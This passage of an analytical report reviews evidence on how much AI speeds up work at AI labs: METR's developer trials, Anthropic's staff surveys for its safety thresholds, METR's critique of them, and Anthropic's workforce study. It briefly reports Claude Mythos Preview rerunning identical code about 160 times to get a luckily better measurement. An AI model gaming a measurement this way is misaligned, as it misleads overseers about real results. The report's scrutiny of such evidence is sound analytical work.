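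The gap matters because most claims about today's tools come from people judging their own speed. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers early in the year, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Even the freelancers in Peng's trial, who had an unusually easy task, became only about 2.3 times as fast. The developers in the 2025 trial believed AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but they were actually 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. The same correction would reduce a reported 3 to 2. But nobody knows whether it applies to different people using much better tools, and trials are harder to run now than in 2025.

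### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source developers. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, from a wider range of projects that included smaller and newer ones. Together they contributed more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026), published in February 2026, reports the results. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

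People soon began citing the 18% figure as METR's new finding. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, points out that METR had actually said the data were too compromised to give a reliable answer. Both intervals include zero, but METR's main concern is who took part and which tasks they submitted.

Developers who expected the most from AI did not join the study. Participants had to do about half of their tasks without AI, and a growing share of developers said they didn't want to, even for pay. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

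In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers who joined said they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Leaving out such tasks can make the measured time saving much too small. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand, or 20 hours in total. AI cuts five of them to 1.8 hours each and the other five to 0.4 hours each, so all ten take 11 hours, a saving of 45%. If the developer submits only the first five, METR measures a saving of 10%.

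Lower pay probably made both problems worse. METR had cut the rate from $150 an hour to $50, so developers earned much less for spending a day on work an agent could do in a morning. METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause, but the pay cut also makes the two trials harder to compare.

Some developers left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to work without AI, and one finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. If developers mostly gave up on the slow tasks, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it is.

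Agents also made it hard to say how long a task took. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes giving an agent instructions, works on something else for an hour while it runs, and then checks the result for 20 minutes. The task took 90 minutes by the clock but 30 minutes of the developer's attention. If the developer reports a time closer to 90 minutes, most of the saving is missing from the data. Some developers also said that their finished work differed between the two conditions, for instance in how many tests they wrote, which a comparison of times does not measure.

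Most of these problems make AI look less useful than it is, so METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound. It also thinks the problems affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits how far off the estimates can be. Based on conversations with participants, METR believes AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. The returning developers' results also suggest an increase, but they are very weak evidence of its size because there were only ten of these developers, working for lower pay and on different tasks.

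In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) used the public data to look for the tasks and developers that gained most from AI. The time saving was 6% over the whole sample, 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a large difference, so the real difference may be smaller. The developer who gained most saved an estimated 25%.

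TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled those at the top of the observed range, which raised the overall saving to 20%. That isn't TFD's best guess, but it shows how much would have to be missing from the sample for the true saving to be that large. The method also can't account for tasks with larger savings than any in the sample, and developers were deliberately keeping out tasks that AI could cut from 20 hours to 2, a saving of 90%.

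### Different tasks, different answers

Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure something narrower than productivity, because people with AI agents choose different work. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* distinguishes uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value, and shows that they can be very different.

Suppose a developer used to fix four bugs a day. With an agent, they fix two in the morning, no faster than before, and spend the afternoon building a dashboard that would have taken three days by hand. The uplift is 1 on the old tasks and 6 on the new one. If the dashboard is worth as much as three bug fixes, the day's work is now worth five bug fixes instead of four, an uplift of 1.25. A trial that uses last year's task list would find no uplift, while the developer might sincerely report being six times as fast.

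METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) tried a method that takes fewer resources than a randomized trial. It had a model read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of METR's technical staff and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. Dividing those estimates by the time people actually spent gave savings factors from about 1.5 to 13. These figures depend on the model's guesses, and the study did not randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI. The figures also count the full time needed to build something by hand, such as a dashboard, even if nobody would have built it without AI.

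### Comparing a newer model with an older one

METR's follow-up article lists several ways to fix the design, including shorter and better-paid trials, and trials in which everyone gets the same task. The post *We need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests a cheap version in which people with the latest tools do about 50 tasks that already have estimates of how long they take by hand. That would cost around $10,000 for each new model, or perhaps ten times as much with experts in AI research. The estimates are the weak point, because nobody in the study does the tasks by hand.

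In the autumn of 2026, METR instead ran a pilot in which every participant used AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, describes how participants were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. They had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an existing model to a narrower purpose. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

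This design avoids most of what went wrong in the follow-up. Participants don't have to give up AI, and METR sets the task, so they can't hold it back. The clock counts only active human time, so it doesn't matter what people do while the agent runs. The task is also much closer to frontier lab work than fixing bugs in a browser library is, because labs spend huge sums on training runs and a faster script lets them run more experiments on the same chips.

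The 1.8 figure measures the gain from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, so it can't be compared with the 19% slowdown of 2025. If Opus 4.6 already made people 1.5 times as fast as they would be without AI, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast on the same task. If Opus 4.6 made no difference, Fable 5 would make them 1.8 times as fast. The figure also doesn't mean that people with Fable 5 ended up with a script 1.8 times as good. The easy improvements usually come first, so a head start of several hours may make the final script only slightly faster. The study was a pilot with a single task, which had a clear score for an agent to optimize. METR published it as a research note, which gets less review than its full reports.

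Evidence from ordinary work is less encouraging. On 12 June 2026 a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 until 1 July, and Claude Code users who had relied on it fell back on older models, mostly Opus 4.8. Yining Hua of Harvard treated the interruption as a natural experiment. The rate at which these developers merged work barely changed, according to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an article that the site labels as AI-generated. Five model upgrades during 2026 didn't reliably raise the rate, though starting to use a coding agent raised it far more than the upgrades did.

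This comparison was not randomized, so other things may have changed in those weeks. Still, both results can be right. Opus 4.8 is a later model than the one in METR's pilot, so developers may have lost less by going back to it. The amount of work merged also depends on reviewers and on what people choose to attempt, whereas METR measured only how fast people could improve one script.

### What the person adds

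A trial of people working with AI can't show whether a lab still needs the people. That requires a comparison with AI working alone, as Chan and colleagues propose. METR (2026), in a July article on measuring how well agents optimise things by themselves, expected people assisted by AI to do significantly better than AI alone in some cases. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, so people evidently still add something there, even with the newest models.

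People may add much less to the speed of coding. In Anthropic's Project Fetch, the task was to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. Rhodes reports in *Anthropic Project Fetch Phase 2* that Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, did the programming about 20 times faster than the previous year's best human team, which had used Opus 4.1 as a tool. Because the later test used a newer model and also removed the people, it doesn't show how a person with Opus 4.7 would have done. The dog also failed to fetch the ball with Opus 4.7's code.

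Physical machines seem to be hard for agents in general. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), a small comparison at a robotics company, developers with an agent finished only 3 of 12 attempts within the time limit on the first day. On one 60-minute task, the two developers without AI finished in 38 and 42 minutes and met every criterion, while the two with the agent ran out of time and met none. The agent helped a little with documentation, though nobody finished it in time. With so few developers, the results are better evidence of which tasks suit an agent than of the average effect.

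### How closely the trials resemble a lab

The work in METR's 2025 trial fairly closely resembles maintaining the systems that a lab uses to serve a model to customers or run a large training job. These systems are big and old enough to have many unwritten rules, and experienced people maintain them. But researchers also write many short scripts for single experiments, where inconsistent style doesn't matter. Those scripts are more like the small new projects on which Becker and colleagues thought AI could already save a lot of time in 2025.

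The tools are a bigger difference. Denicola works on Google's Chrome browser, and company policy at the time ruled out Cursor, Claude Code and Copilot for that job, so the trial was Denicola's first serious use of an agent. Denicola also didn't write project-specific instructions for the agent, judging that nine tasks were too few to justify the effort. The effort would be worthwhile at a lab with hundreds of engineers in the same codebase, where staff use agents every day. METR's participants also worked on one task at a time. Denicola would now write detailed descriptions of all nine tasks, run nine agents at once and check each one's work, which is closer to how many lab engineers work today.

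Google's 2024 trial is the only one of these trials that tested engineers at a company with its own frontier lab on a task like their normal work, but it predates capable agents. METR's pilot used the most relevant task and the most recent models. None of the trials covers the rest of a researcher's job, such as choosing which experiment should get scarce chips or working out why a result looks wrong after a week of training. METR's 2025 tasks took two hours on average, and its pilot lasted eight hours.

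A trial inside a lab would run into the same refusals as METR's follow-up, and probably more of them, since few engineers at Anthropic or OpenAI would agree to write half their code by hand. But a lab could copy the pilot by giving a new model, once it is ready for internal use, to a randomly chosen half of its engineers a few weeks before the rest, then comparing how long the two halves take on work that both have to do. The result would cover only the gain from the newer model, but it would come from the engineers and codebases most relevant to this report.

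## What lab staff report about their own work

Surveying staff is much cheaper than running a trial. Since 2025, Anthropic has repeatedly asked its engineers and researchers how much more they get done with its models, and whether a model could do the whole job of a junior researcher. For a time, the company's safety rules depended on the answer to the second question. OpenAI's research on its own employees has mainly measured how much they use its agents.

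### Anthropic's 2025 study of its engineers

For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them in August 2025, when its best models were Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It also analysed 200,000 transcripts of staff using Claude Code, from February and August of that year.

Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked respondents how Claude affected their productivity, with answers in bands such as "I get 40-60% more done in the same time". On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work and got 50% more done. They estimated that a year earlier these figures were 28% and 20%. The average productivity gain is only approximate because the top band, "more than 100%", which 14% chose, includes both people who are twice as productive and people who are ten times as productive.

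More than half of respondents said they could "fully delegate" between 0 and 20% of their work. This was the lowest band, so it includes people who could delegate nothing. Anthropic notes that respondents may have understood "fully delegate" differently, with some counting only work that needs no checking and others including work that needs a quick look.

Around half of the reported 50% gain may be additional work, since an estimated 27% of Claude-assisted work wouldn't otherwise have happened. Suppose an engineer used to finish 100 units of work and now finishes 150. Claude helps with 59% of the 150, or about 88 units, and 27% of those, about 24 units, are extra work. Output on the work the engineer would have done anyway has risen by only 26%. This calculation is rough because it multiplies averages of rough answers. Some of the additional work was minor, such as dashboards and small repairs.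 Some was probably very valuable to the lab. The team that trains new Claude models, for example, used Claude Code mostly to build new features, and much of that was running extra experiments.

Claude Code transcripts record how staff used the tool, so they don't depend on anyone's memory. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions that Claude Code took without human input roughly doubled, from an average of 9.8 to 21.2 per transcript, while the number of times a person stepped in fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Designing and planning code rose from 1% of use to 10%. Staff were delegating more, but the transcripts don't measure how much more they finished. As evidence of increased output, Anthropic cites a 67% rise in merged pull requests per engineer per day when its engineers adopted Claude Code.

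Anthropic openly acknowledges the survey's weaknesses. About half of the responses came from posts on internal message channels, and the rest came from direct messages to 207 people, of whom 31% replied. People with strong feelings about Claude were probably more likely to respond. The first item on the form was the respondent's name, and all respondents worked for Anthropic, which sells Claude.

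### The junior researcher as a safety threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable. Until early 2026, one of the policy's thresholds, AI R&D-4, was the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher". Anthropic worried that such a model could speed up AI progress until the company's methods of assessing and limiting risk no longer worked. It also treated skill at AI research as an early warning of more general autonomy, which would make a model with harmful goals more dangerous. If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have to secure it against theft and explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals.

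At first, automated tests were enough to show that a model couldn't replace a junior researcher, because models failed tasks that a junior researcher can do. The tests could no longer rule this out once models began to pass them. Claude Opus 4.5 roughly reached the pass marks in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 exceeded most of them in February 2026. In one test, which asks a model to make a small program run faster, Anthropic judged a 300-fold speed-up to be equivalent to about 40 hours of an expert's work. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental setup.

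In its system card (testing report) for Opus 4.5, Anthropic argued that passing these tests was still far short of doing a junior researcher's job. The tests covered short, well-defined tasks, whereas the job requires staying on course for weeks, investigating problems and working with other people. Anthropic therefore asked its staff about the model's effect on real research, which it thought might be a more accurate guide than another fixed set of tasks.

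### What staff said about Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6

Anthropic surveyed 18 of its technical staff about Opus 4.5. Most were among its 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, and each spent more than two hours testing the model on their own work. Their median estimate of the productivity gain was 100% (2x), and the mean was 220% (3.2x). Two called the model a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with significant caveats, but none of the 18 thought it had crossed the threshold.

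Under Anthropic's rule, the survey would count as evidence that the model had not reached the threshold if fewer than half of participants thought the model could completely automate a junior researcher and the median uplift was below 3. Both conditions held, though the second would not have if the company had used the mean instead of the median. Most participants said they would rather lose Opus 4.5 than Claude Code, so a large part of the gain came from the tool rather than the newest model.

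Anthropic surveyed 16 people about Opus 4.6, deliberately including infrastructure and maintenance staff as well as enthusiasts. It asked whether the model was more likely than not to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to its tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it.

Some of those five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and concluded that they either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. The system card's summary therefore gives the result as 0 of 16.

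Estimates of the productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%. Without the person who answered 700%, the mean would have been about 115%. The median for Opus 4.5 was also 100%, but the earlier group was mostly heavy users, so the new model may still be better.

Anthropic called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model". Besides a staff survey, its evidence included real research tasks that Opus 4.6 had failed and that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi responded "Yikes" to resting such a decision on a staff survey, but agreed with the decision and thought other companies' systems were worse.

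### METR's review of the February survey

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) then used the survey as its main evidence that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was "very low". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, found that the survey provided little evidence about that risk. Anthropic had given METR the survey questions, which were not public.

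METR's most damaging point is that the lowest answer staff could choose, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", covered every probability below 50%. If all 16 had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could soon replace a junior researcher, they would all have answered "unlikely", even though nobody would call a 40% chance very low. METR also doubted that people can judge AI's effect on their own work, since developers in its 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. It doubted even more that they can judge what a model they have barely used could do with better tools.

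The framing may also have made people more likely to answer "unlikely". The survey's title referred to ASL-4, the stricter safety level that a positive result could trigger, and staff read in its opening lines that Anthropic would use it to rule that level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Anthropic then followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, so the follow-up could lower the count but not raise it. METR saw summaries of these exchanges and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

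One of the five never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up. The accurate result was therefore 15 people who answered "unlikely" and one who gave no direct answer, rather than 0 of 16. The survey had also asked about "modest" improvements to the tools. The risk report left out that word, which made the result sound stronger than it was.

METR treated the number of respondents as a minor issue, but it matters for a claim this broad. The 16 respondents weren't chosen at random. Even if 16 randomly chosen staff had all answered "unlikely", up to about 17% of the whole staff could have disagreed, at the 95% confidence level.

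METR's other objection would apply even to a perfect survey. If AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis but people still chose the direction of research, research would not be fully automated, but progress could still speed up enormously.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports that the model had automated any important field in the months since its release. It recommended keeping the surveys but using more respondents, neutral wording and an answer option such as "<1% chance". Anthropic could veto publication of the review, so there is reason for some caution about the review's independence, but Anthropic made no redactions and the published criticism is fairly harsh.

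### Mythos Preview and a higher threshold

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a survey of 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic did not discuss the question with respondents this time, but suspected that doing so would lower these numbers, as it had in February. Five of 16 people had initially given similar answers about Opus 4.6, so the raw results hardly changed between the two models. Surveys this small could easily miss a real improvement.

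By then the survey question no longer matched the threshold. Anthropic had rewritten its policy in February, and under version 3.1 a model crosses the threshold if it can substitute for all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated AI research dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

This is a much higher bar, since a model that could replace every junior researcher but no senior ones would have crossed the old threshold but wouldn't meet the first of the new conditions. The change has a reasonable motive, because the danger Anthropic describes is AI development accelerating itself, and automating one junior job wouldn't cause that. Its practical effect was also limited, because Anthropic had already committed in November 2025 to writing sabotage risk reports for every model clearly more capable than Opus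 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the old threshold.

The question about juniors is still useful as an early indicator, because a model that can't replace junior researchers can hardly replace the entire research staff. But as METR pointed out, such a model might still accelerate research a great deal, so a unanimous "no" in the survey can't rule out the second condition.

Anthropic based its April decision more on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and watched how they used the model, than on the survey. It also published some of the model's failures. After optimising a program, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments, most of which repeated identical code to get a better measurement by chance. In its notes, the model described one such run as "Pure grind — same code, lucky measurement".

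These answers are already about an older generation of models, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came out in June. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) finds that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low that summer, but noticeably less confidently.

### What "four times as productive" means

Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had made its staff about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that the company published almost nothing on how it had asked staff about their productivity, and that the figure could mean several things.

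When lab staff say AI makes them four times as productive, they might mean that it helps as much as if every employee worked four times as fast without AI on everything, including meetings and thinking. They might mean that it helps as much as having four times as many employees with the same mix of skills, which would be less useful because adding people doesn't speed up work that has to happen in sequence. Or they might mean that last week's work would have taken four weeks without AI. This last figure can be very high even when the benefit is small, if much of the work was extra work that staff wouldn't have done without AI.

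Redwood Research, an outsider, guesses with low confidence that the true figure in the first sense was about 1.55, and that well-informed Anthropic employees would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4. But an employee could honestly report 4 in the third sense and 1.5 in the first. For the same reason, METR focused its own survey of 349 technical workers on value rather than speed.

### Twice as fast but still needed

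Staff can say, without contradicting themselves, that a model doubles their output and that it can't replace the most junior person on the team. Suppose an engineer spends 22 hours of a 40-hour week on tasks that Claude makes ten times as fast, and 18 hours on tasks where it doesn't help. The same work now takes 2.2 + 18 = 20.2 hours, so output per hour roughly doubles. But Claude still can't replace the engineer, because almost half of the original hours went to tasks it can't do.

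Average uplift can be large even if a model saves no time on some tasks, but to replace someone, the model must be able to do the hardest necessary part of the job. In both the Opus 4.6 and the Mythos Preview surveys, staff said the models lacked taste and struggled to manage ambiguous week-long tasks and understand the organisation's priorities. Several said Opus 4.6 had sometimes finished a junior researcher's week-long task in under a day with "some human handholding". That help barely reduces the uplift, but a person still has to provide it.

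Some of the staff who thought Opus 4.6 could replace a junior employee also reported very little productivity uplift. These answers seem inconsistent, because if an agent could do a junior's whole job, staff could run many copies of it, and anyone with enough junior work to hand out should get much more done. These respondents had probably misunderstood one of the questions.

Bias may also push the two answers in opposite directions. Anthropic admits that employees might exaggerate how much its product helps them, while METR thought the framing of the February survey could lead employees to understate what the model could do. Employees may be more comfortable reporting a large uplift and firmly ruling out replacement than giving accurate answers.

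Neither answer determines how many junior researchers a lab will hire, because that also depends on how much more output the lab wants. A lab that wanted no more output could cut staff even if no model could do any one person's job.

### What staff can see that a trial can't

Anthropic replied to METR's 2025 trial by saying that its staff choose well which tasks to give Claude. The employees it interviewed said they gave Claude tasks that were dull, self-contained or easy to check, and kept for themselves the kind of work on which AI had slowed down METR's developers.

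This is partly convincing. The developers in METR's trial could also decide not to use AI on a task, but unlike lab engineers, they couldn't switch to tasks that suited it better. The gain from AI in a real work week could well be larger than in such a trial.

Staff also see things outsiders can't, because they use models before release, on private code and on projects that last for months. Redwood Research thinks careful surveys of employees, managers and leaders are among the best available ways to measure uplift from unreleased models. It would rather survey people who have thought hard about what uplift means than a representative sample.

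People can probably report a mistake they had to fix more reliably than they can estimate how long a task would have taken without AI. Staff described largely the same weaknesses in the two 2026 surveys, and some of these also appear in the failures that Anthropic published. In one of those failures, a user asked Mythos Preview twice to check the facts in a tutorial it had written, and still found errors.

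## How work and hiring have changed inside the labs

In October 2026 Anthropic published a study of its own workforce based on company records, which show what staff produce, how they spend the day and whom the company hires, as well as what surveys capture about staff beliefs. Wilmers and colleagues found that juniors were getting a much smaller share of the company's technical jobs while its agents took on more of the work. Technical hiring as a whole kept growing. The study is fairly good evidence that AI has weakened Anthropic's demand for junior engineers, but much weaker evidence that AI has reduced its demand for engineers overall.

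### How Anthropic counts an agent's hours

Wilmers and colleagues combined employment records, logs of AI use, calendars, Slack activity, staff surveys and interviewers' scorecards for job candidates. They also interviewed 17 employees. They think Anthropic could be a leading indicator for the wider economy because it has rebuilt so much of its work around AI. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a detailed Korean summary, points out that outsiders can't check the results because Anthropic published totals and charts but not the data behind them.

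The most widely repeated figure is that by August 2026, agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. The researchers calculated agent hours by adding up the running time of interactive sessions, which employees started and directed, and of any other agents that took on part of the job. This total includes the time a model spent generating text and using tools, but leaves out any wait of more than 30 minutes. The researchers calculated employee hours by multiplying the number of employees by 40 hours a week.

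A ratio of six to one means 240 agent hours a week for each employee, equivalent to six agents running throughout a 40-hour week or more than one running day and night. In the research organisation, the ratio was 19 to one, or 760 agent hours a week per person. These are averages, so a few people running large groups of agents could account for much of the total.

The ratio is probably too high because it assumes a 40-hour week. If staff work 60 hours, 240 agent hours give a ratio of four, not six. The agent total excludes only long waits, so it could also count some shorter pauses as work. Hours measure activity rather than results, so three agents that each spend an hour on the same bug add three hours to the total.

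A broader count adds agents that run without an employee directing the session. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that all agents together first worked more hours than people in March 2026. *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a Guardian article, gives the month as May. The later date may refer only to interactive sessions.

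### Output per person

*The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) lists changes since December 2025 in a measure that researchers chose for each role. Commits per engineer reached 5.1 times their December level. Queries per data scientist and contracts per legal employee both reached 3.1 times, deals per salesperson 1.7 times, and hires per recruiter 1.4 times.

Engineers may have gained most because agents are best at coding, or because engineers can easily raise their commit counts by splitting up changes. Dominguez trusts the commit figure least of all the numbers in the study. Anthropic's earlier figures for merged code are another reason for caution, because lines per engineer grew only about 3.2 times between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. The dates don't match exactly, but if commits grew faster than lines over roughly the same months, the average commit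 got smaller. The researchers warn that more code isn't necessarily better code and may not help the business.

Anthropic's rapid growth makes the other figures hard to interpret, because salespeople close more deals when customers are eager for the product, and recruiters have an easier time at a famous company. The researchers also found that Anthropic's revenue per employee was two to four times that of Google in 2003 and Meta in 2009, when each was about as old as Anthropic is now. But an AI lab spends an enormous amount on chips, so some of its revenue per employee is a return on hardware rather than on the employees' work.

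Staff outside engineering have also started doing small engineering jobs. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) reports that their use of AI for coding rose from twice per person per month in August 2025 to 90 times in May 2026. One salesperson built a dashboard in three or four hours. Zhou says this would previously have taken engineers several days, though an engineer might never have found time for it. AI can therefore take over engineering work even when the people using it aren't engineers.

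### The 192 engineers who adopted agents

To separate the effect of agents from that of the company's growth, the researchers compared 192 engineers who had adopted coding agents with 74 who had not. An engineer counted as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions. The method, which economists call two-way fixed effects, can be written as

output = a + m + βD + e

Here a is the engineer's usual output, m is whatever raised or lowered everybody's output that month, and e is chance variation. D is 0 before the engineer adopts agents and 1 afterwards, so β is the estimated effect of adoption.

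Suppose one engineer starts using agents and goes from 20 commits a month to 50, while another goes from 20 to 26 over the same period without them. The second engineer's increase suggests that the first would have made six of the 30 extra commits anyway, so the estimated effect of the agents is 24 commits a month.

华尔街见闻 reports that engineers' code output rose quickly after they adopted agents, by more than chance could easily explain. This is better evidence than the fivefold rise in commits, because a busier company or a new deadline would affect both the engineers who had adopted agents and those who had not.

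The comparison was still not an experiment, because nobody assigned engineers to use agents or go without. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes the study's own statement that "tool adoption is not random". The method removes lasting differences between engineers, such as speed, but not changes that happen just as an engineer adopts the tool. For example, an engineer who moves from planning a project to building it will write more code that month and also has a new reason to try an agent. If they adopt one then, the calculation counts the whole increase as the agent's effect.

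The estimate may be biased in other ways. Engineers at Anthropic who still avoid agents are probably unusual, perhaps because agents are bad at their kind of work, so they are a poor guide to how adopters would have done without agents. They may also have less time to write code because they have to review the extra code that adopters produce, which would widen the gap between the groups. And when people adopt at different times, the method includes early adopters in the comparison group for later ones, which distorts the estimate if people get better with practice.

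### Checking the quality of the code

The researchers also checked whether the additional code was worse by comparing code from agents with code the same person had written by hand in the same month and the same directory of the codebase. This design is sensible because it avoids comparing a careful engineer's code with a careless one's, or an old and delicate system with a new one.

They followed each piece of code for 90 days and measured how much of it engineers deleted, both overall and to fix bugs. They also counted the changes that engineers explicitly reversed. The other signs of trouble they looked for were comments that switch off automatic style checks, notes marking work as unfinished, and tests that pass or fail unpredictably. They found no significant difference in how often engineers deleted or reversed code written by agents and code written by people.

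This makes it less likely that the extra commits were mostly worthless. But engineers delete code when it causes trouble, so useless code that causes none, such as a dashboard nobody opens, can survive. Ninety days is also short compared with the life of a large system, where a poor design may not cause problems for a year or two. And the comparison requires engineers who still write some code by hand, so it excludes those who have stopped, who probably have the most agent code to check.

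### Waiting agents and busy people

Agents in interactive sessions spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person. Anthropic concludes that human attention is now the main limit on what agents produce.

That may be right, but the waiting time alone isn't enough to show it. Hochstein notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs very little, unlike an idle engineer, so it makes sense to leave ten agents waiting if that means a highly paid engineer never has to wait. Some of the waiting may also just be sessions that people left open over lunch.

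The volume of text is better evidence of a bottleneck. The researchers converted the output of each department's agents into reading time, assuming 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. An employee would need 12 hours to read a week's output in marketing and communications, 26 hours in legal, policy and trust, and 43 hours in finance and accounting. In engineering and research, it would take 424 hours, more than twice the number of hours in a week.

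By the same assumptions, 424 hours is about 6.4 million words, or 8.5 million tokens, per person per week. Engineers don't need to read all of it, since much of it is presumably intermediate work that matters only if the result is wrong. But staff have to choose what to check, and agents don't help them much with that. One engineer compared agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger.

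Staff have responded by building tools to manage the agents. One engineer set up an agent to sort through the requests from all the other agents. The study calls this meta-work, which includes writing reusable instructions for Claude, planning and reviewing work for other agents, building dashboards to monitor them, and documenting how to work with them. Meta-work rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, and reached 29% among infrastructure staff. Over a year, the number of standing instructions for agents grew from a few hundred to 8,500.

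The 22% is a share of chats, although Bot Mutiny's summary presents it as a share of employees' time. An automatic classifier read 2,000 one-line chat summaries and labeled each as meta-work or not. A two-minute chat may therefore count as much as one that takes all afternoon, and the sample excludes work done away from Claude. In an April 2026 survey, 20% of answers to an open question about daily work described moving from doing the work to managing Claudes. That fits the trend, but it doesn't measure how much of their time employees spend managing Claudes.

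The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Part of the increase comes from the company's growth and from its hiring of more non-technical staff, who may have more meetings. But technical staff who don't manage anyone still spent 16% more time in meetings, and Quiroz-Gutierrez takes this as a sign that people now do more of the coordinating and deciding while agents do the repetitive coding. The increase could also be because a company three times the size is harder to coordinate.

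Some employees kept their jobs after AI took over their old tasks. A product design team used to write short text for Anthropic's website, including the greetings on Claude's home page. In spring 2026 the team began using AI to write this text, and then moved on to writing prompts for Claude and tests of its abilities. Employees with at least a year at the company were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month in 2026 than in 2025. Anthropic says it tracks which jobs are at risk and tries to move people before their work runs out.

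### Fewer juniors among new hires

Between March 2025 and June 2026, the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, and the junior share of its technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. By June 2026, only 6% of its technical job adverts were for juniors. In non-technical departments, juniors stayed at about a quarter of both hires and staff.

In January 2026, managers began to talk about needing fewer junior technical staff. This started in the teams that used Claude most, which had found they could leave more and more of their coding and debugging to it. New models then strengthened this view. One employee recalled that the models had greatly helped performance engineers in particular, which "basically overnight changed what we were looking for". By April, engineering and research teams had made junior hiring a lower priority.

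That month, most managers who answered a survey said AI had led them to hire for different skills. Roughly one in three managers of machine-learning teams and one in five managers of software teams said it had led them to hire fewer people. These figures don't show how many fewer people were hired, since a manager who hired eight people instead of ten because of AI counts the same as one who stopped hiring altogether.

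Interviewers' score cards suggest that managers now put more weight on skill with AI tools. The researchers used an automatic classifier to read the notes on several thousand people hired since 2024. Mentions of this skill rose from about 5% to 15% for technical candidates and from about 7% to 28% for non-technical ones. For technical candidates, comments on autonomy and judgement grew the most, while specialist knowledge became a smaller part of the assessment. One manager expected models to remain uneven in their abilities, so wanted people who could switch between fields.

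This complicates the idea that labs now simply want experts. If seniors differed from juniors mainly in their knowledge of a field, interviewers should be giving it more attention. Hochstein thinks staff now trust agents with the well-defined tasks that juniors usually get, but not with work that requires the judgement or independence expected of a senior engineer. However, the score cards cover only people the company hired, so they can't show whether it rejected juniors for lacking those qualities.

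### A change in mix and a change in numbers

These junior figures are all percentages of a company that tripled in size in a year. The number of technical hires also kept rising, but sales, finance and recruiting grew faster, so the technical share of all staff fell from 61% to 56%.

The number of junior engineers may well have gone up. Suppose a lab grows from 1,000 people to 3,000 and its staff mix changes as Anthropic's did. Its technical staff grow from 610 to 1,680. Juniors fall from 21% of technical staff to 14%, but their number nearly doubles, from about 128 to about 235. This is only a rough illustration, because Anthropic's percentages cover slightly different periods.

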